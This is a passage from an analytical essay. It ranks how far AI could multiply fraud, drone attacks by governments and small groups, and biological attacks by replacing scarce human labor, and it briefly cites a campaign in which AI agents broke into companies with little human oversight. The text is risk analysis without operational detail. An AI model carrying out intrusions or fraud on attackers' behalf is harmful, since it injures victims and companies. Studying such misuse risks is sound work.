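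For a government that already owns the weapons, the more important change may be that it needs fewer people to obey its orders. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and a ruler who expects refusal may not give the order. Autonomous weapons would still depend on technicians and factory workers, but those people might not know the target until after the attack. But armies also guard buildings, search homes and control territory for years, which is much harder with drones alone.

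### How far the labor argument carries

The table ranks these fields by how much the number of attacks could grow if AI replaced the scarce labor.

| Rank | Field | Scarce labor | What software can do | What runs short next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud | People to talk to victims | Most of the conversation | People who close deals, victims with money |
| 2 | Drone attacks by governments | Pilots | Flying, and increasingly choosing targets | Drones, explosives, launch crews |
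| 3 | Drone attacks by small groups | Pilots | The same | The same supplies, much sooner |
| 4 | Biological attacks | People with laboratory skill and judgment | Planning, analysis, some control of machines | Laboratories, materials, hands-on work |

Fraud comes first because most of its labor is conversation, and each additional conversation requires only more computing. The same reasoning places fraud close to computer intrusion, but the evidence for fraud is weaker. In the Cairn campaign, agents broke into companies with little human attention, while the best evidence on long scams comes from an experiment with 22 people and from interviews that mostly describe AI as a helper.

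Drones rank lower because each attack uses up equipment, even if it takes little labor. Governments rank above small groups because they can buy or build enough drones that a shortage of pilots could limit their attacks.

Biology comes last because agents can't yet do most of the physical work, and because the number of attempts matters less there. A scammer needs many victims, but a single release of a contagious disease could cause enormous harm, so one more person able to carry out such an attack could matter more than thousands of additional scams. This makes uplift a better measure of risk in biology than in fraud or intrusion, as long as the trials include real laboratory work and current models. If laboratories start running without skilled staff, evaluators will also have to measure how much of the work an agent can do by itself.
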